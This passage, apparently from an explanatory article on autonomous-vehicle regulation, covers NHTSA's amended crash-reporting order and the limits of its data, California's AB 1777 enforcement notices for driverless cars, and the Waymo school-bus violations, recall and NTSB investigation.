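The rule that Cruise broke is still in force, as amended by NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). It covers self-driving systems (Level 3 and above) and Level 2 driver assistance. The order applies to a crash on a public road if, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, the system was on or someone tried and failed to switch it on. Without those 30 seconds, a company would not have to report a crash if the system had handed control back to the driver just before impact.

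The company must report a crash within five days if anyone dies or goes to hospital, if an air bag inflates, or if a vehicle hits someone outside a car, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For self-driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed away. Less serious crashes of self-driving cars go into a monthly report.

| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
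| Deadline after a serious crash | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days |
| Level 2 car in a crash where the only trigger is a tow-away | Report required | No report |
| Minor crash of a self-driving car | Monthly report, whatever the damage | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, with exceptions |

A crash that causes less than $1,000 in damage still requires a report if the self-driving car hit another vehicle or an object, or was the only vehicle involved. The new threshold therefore mainly exempts minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the self-driving car.

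The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says the changes are meant to streamline the process and focus on critical safety information. The longer deadline has some merit, since Cruise filed its first report within a day and got it wrong. But Cruise's staff already knew about the dragging, and their second report, eight days later, was no better. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the changes as easing some duties significantly but leaving the basic structure alone. Some had speculated that the new administration would abolish the order. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) welcomes its survival but objects that NHTSA did little about companies that report too few crashes.

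### Why the counts cannot rank companies

NHTSA publishes the reports, but comparing companies' safety requires knowing how many miles their cars drove as well as how many crashes they had. Suppose company A reports 100 crashes and company B reports 20. If A's cars drove 50 million miles and B's drove 4 million, A had 2 crashes per million miles and B had 5. The order does not require companies to report their mileage, so NHTSA's crash data alone cannot provide these rates.

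Adding mileage would still not make the reports comparable, because companies differ in how much they know about their own crashes. A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it, which may come from the car's data, a customer's complaint or a news story. A robotaxi company monitors its cars constantly and hears about nearly every scrape. A manufacturer that has sold cars with Level 2 assistance may never hear about a crash if the car doesn't transmit data and the owner doesn't complain. If company B learns of only half its crashes, its true rate is 10 per million miles, five times A's, even though B reported far fewer crashes.

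Two companies may also report the same crash, for example the maker of the car and the maker of its software. The reports include crashes regardless of who was at fault, and a car operating in city traffic will have more minor collisions than one on a motorway. NHTSA warns that users must understand these limitations to interpret the data correctly.

American railways already have to report trips as well as failures of their automatic protection, and NHTSA has considered a similar requirement for driverless cars. Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reports that the agency planned a permanent rule that might have required fleet sizes and miles travelled. The 2025 amendment included neither. In 2026 NHTSA invited comments on the reporting programme until 25 June, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*.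 The current order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews it. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, which makes its crash rates easier to check but does not help anyone check the rates of competitors that publish nothing.

### A traffic ticket without a driver

Crash reports also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Police normally ticket drivers for it. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. They could not write a ticket because there was no driver, so they contacted the company and let the car go.

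California had already passed a law to deal with this, AB 1777, but it took effect only on 1 July 2026. If a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, a police officer can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, which must pass it on to the DMV. The officer no longer needs to find a driver, and the DMV gets a record of violations that doesn't depend on the company noticing them.

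In 2023 San Francisco's fire department complained of dozens of incidents in which driverless cars blocked fire engines or drove into emergency scenes. The law now also requires companies to keep a telephone line open for emergency services and to equip each car so that crews beside it can talk to remote staff. Officials can send the company an electronic message marking an area as closed, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area.

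This is a priority rule, because an instruction from the emergency services overrides the software's chosen route. It should work well for a fire that lasts hours, but it is less useful in the first moments, because a car at 25 mph can travel about 1.3 km in two minutes. A crew that finds a car blocking the street has to rely on somebody answering the voice link quickly. Regulations the DMV adopted in 2026 require companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

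The main objection to the notices is that they carry no fine, although a human driver would be fined for the same violation, but a few hundred dollars would hardly affect a company of this size. The Cruise case suggests that the threat to a permit matters much more. Besides suspending a permit, the DMV can now use the new regulations to restrict the size of a fleet or the places and conditions in which it drives. It can therefore respond more easily to a pattern of smaller violations that would not justify closing down a whole service.

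### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a witness in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around a bus displaying these signals. NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, Texas, where cameras on the buses record illegal passing, the school district counted 19 violations by Waymo cars between August and November.

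Texas law treats the owner of a self-driving system as its operator under traffic law, so the district could issue tickets, but the tickets did not solve the problem. A district police official said that 98 percent of people who get one such ticket do not get another, but that Waymo's system did not seem to be learning. A ticket works on a human driver because the driver remembers it. Waymo's cars all use the same software, so they can all repeat the same mistake until engineers change the software.

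A recall applies to the whole fleet. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars. It had already installed a new version by mid-November, so no car had to go to a garage. The recall still put the defect and the remedy on the public record and allowed NHTSA to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Cruise had recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update a month after the San Francisco crash, according to Newsday.

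NHTSA can order a recall, but it usually investigates until the company files one voluntarily. Ballard Spahr (2023), a law firm, reports that the agency had used the crash reports to encourage several recalls of self-driving systems. Some in the industry question whether the recall rules should apply to prototypes still being tested by their manufacturers. The Uber car in Tempe was such a prototype, and the danger a car poses to pedestrians does not depend on whether it is on sale.

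The new software in Waymo's recall did not stop the violations. The Austin district recorded more of them after the update, and by January 2026 the total was above 20. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while children were getting on and off the buses, but the company refused. Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. That may be true on average, but drivers have to stop for school buses regardless of their safety record.

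The NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. It found that in one of the Austin cases, the car had stopped and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Engineers can change how the software uses such an answer, but the recall rules cover vehicles and equipment, not how a company trains its remote assistants.
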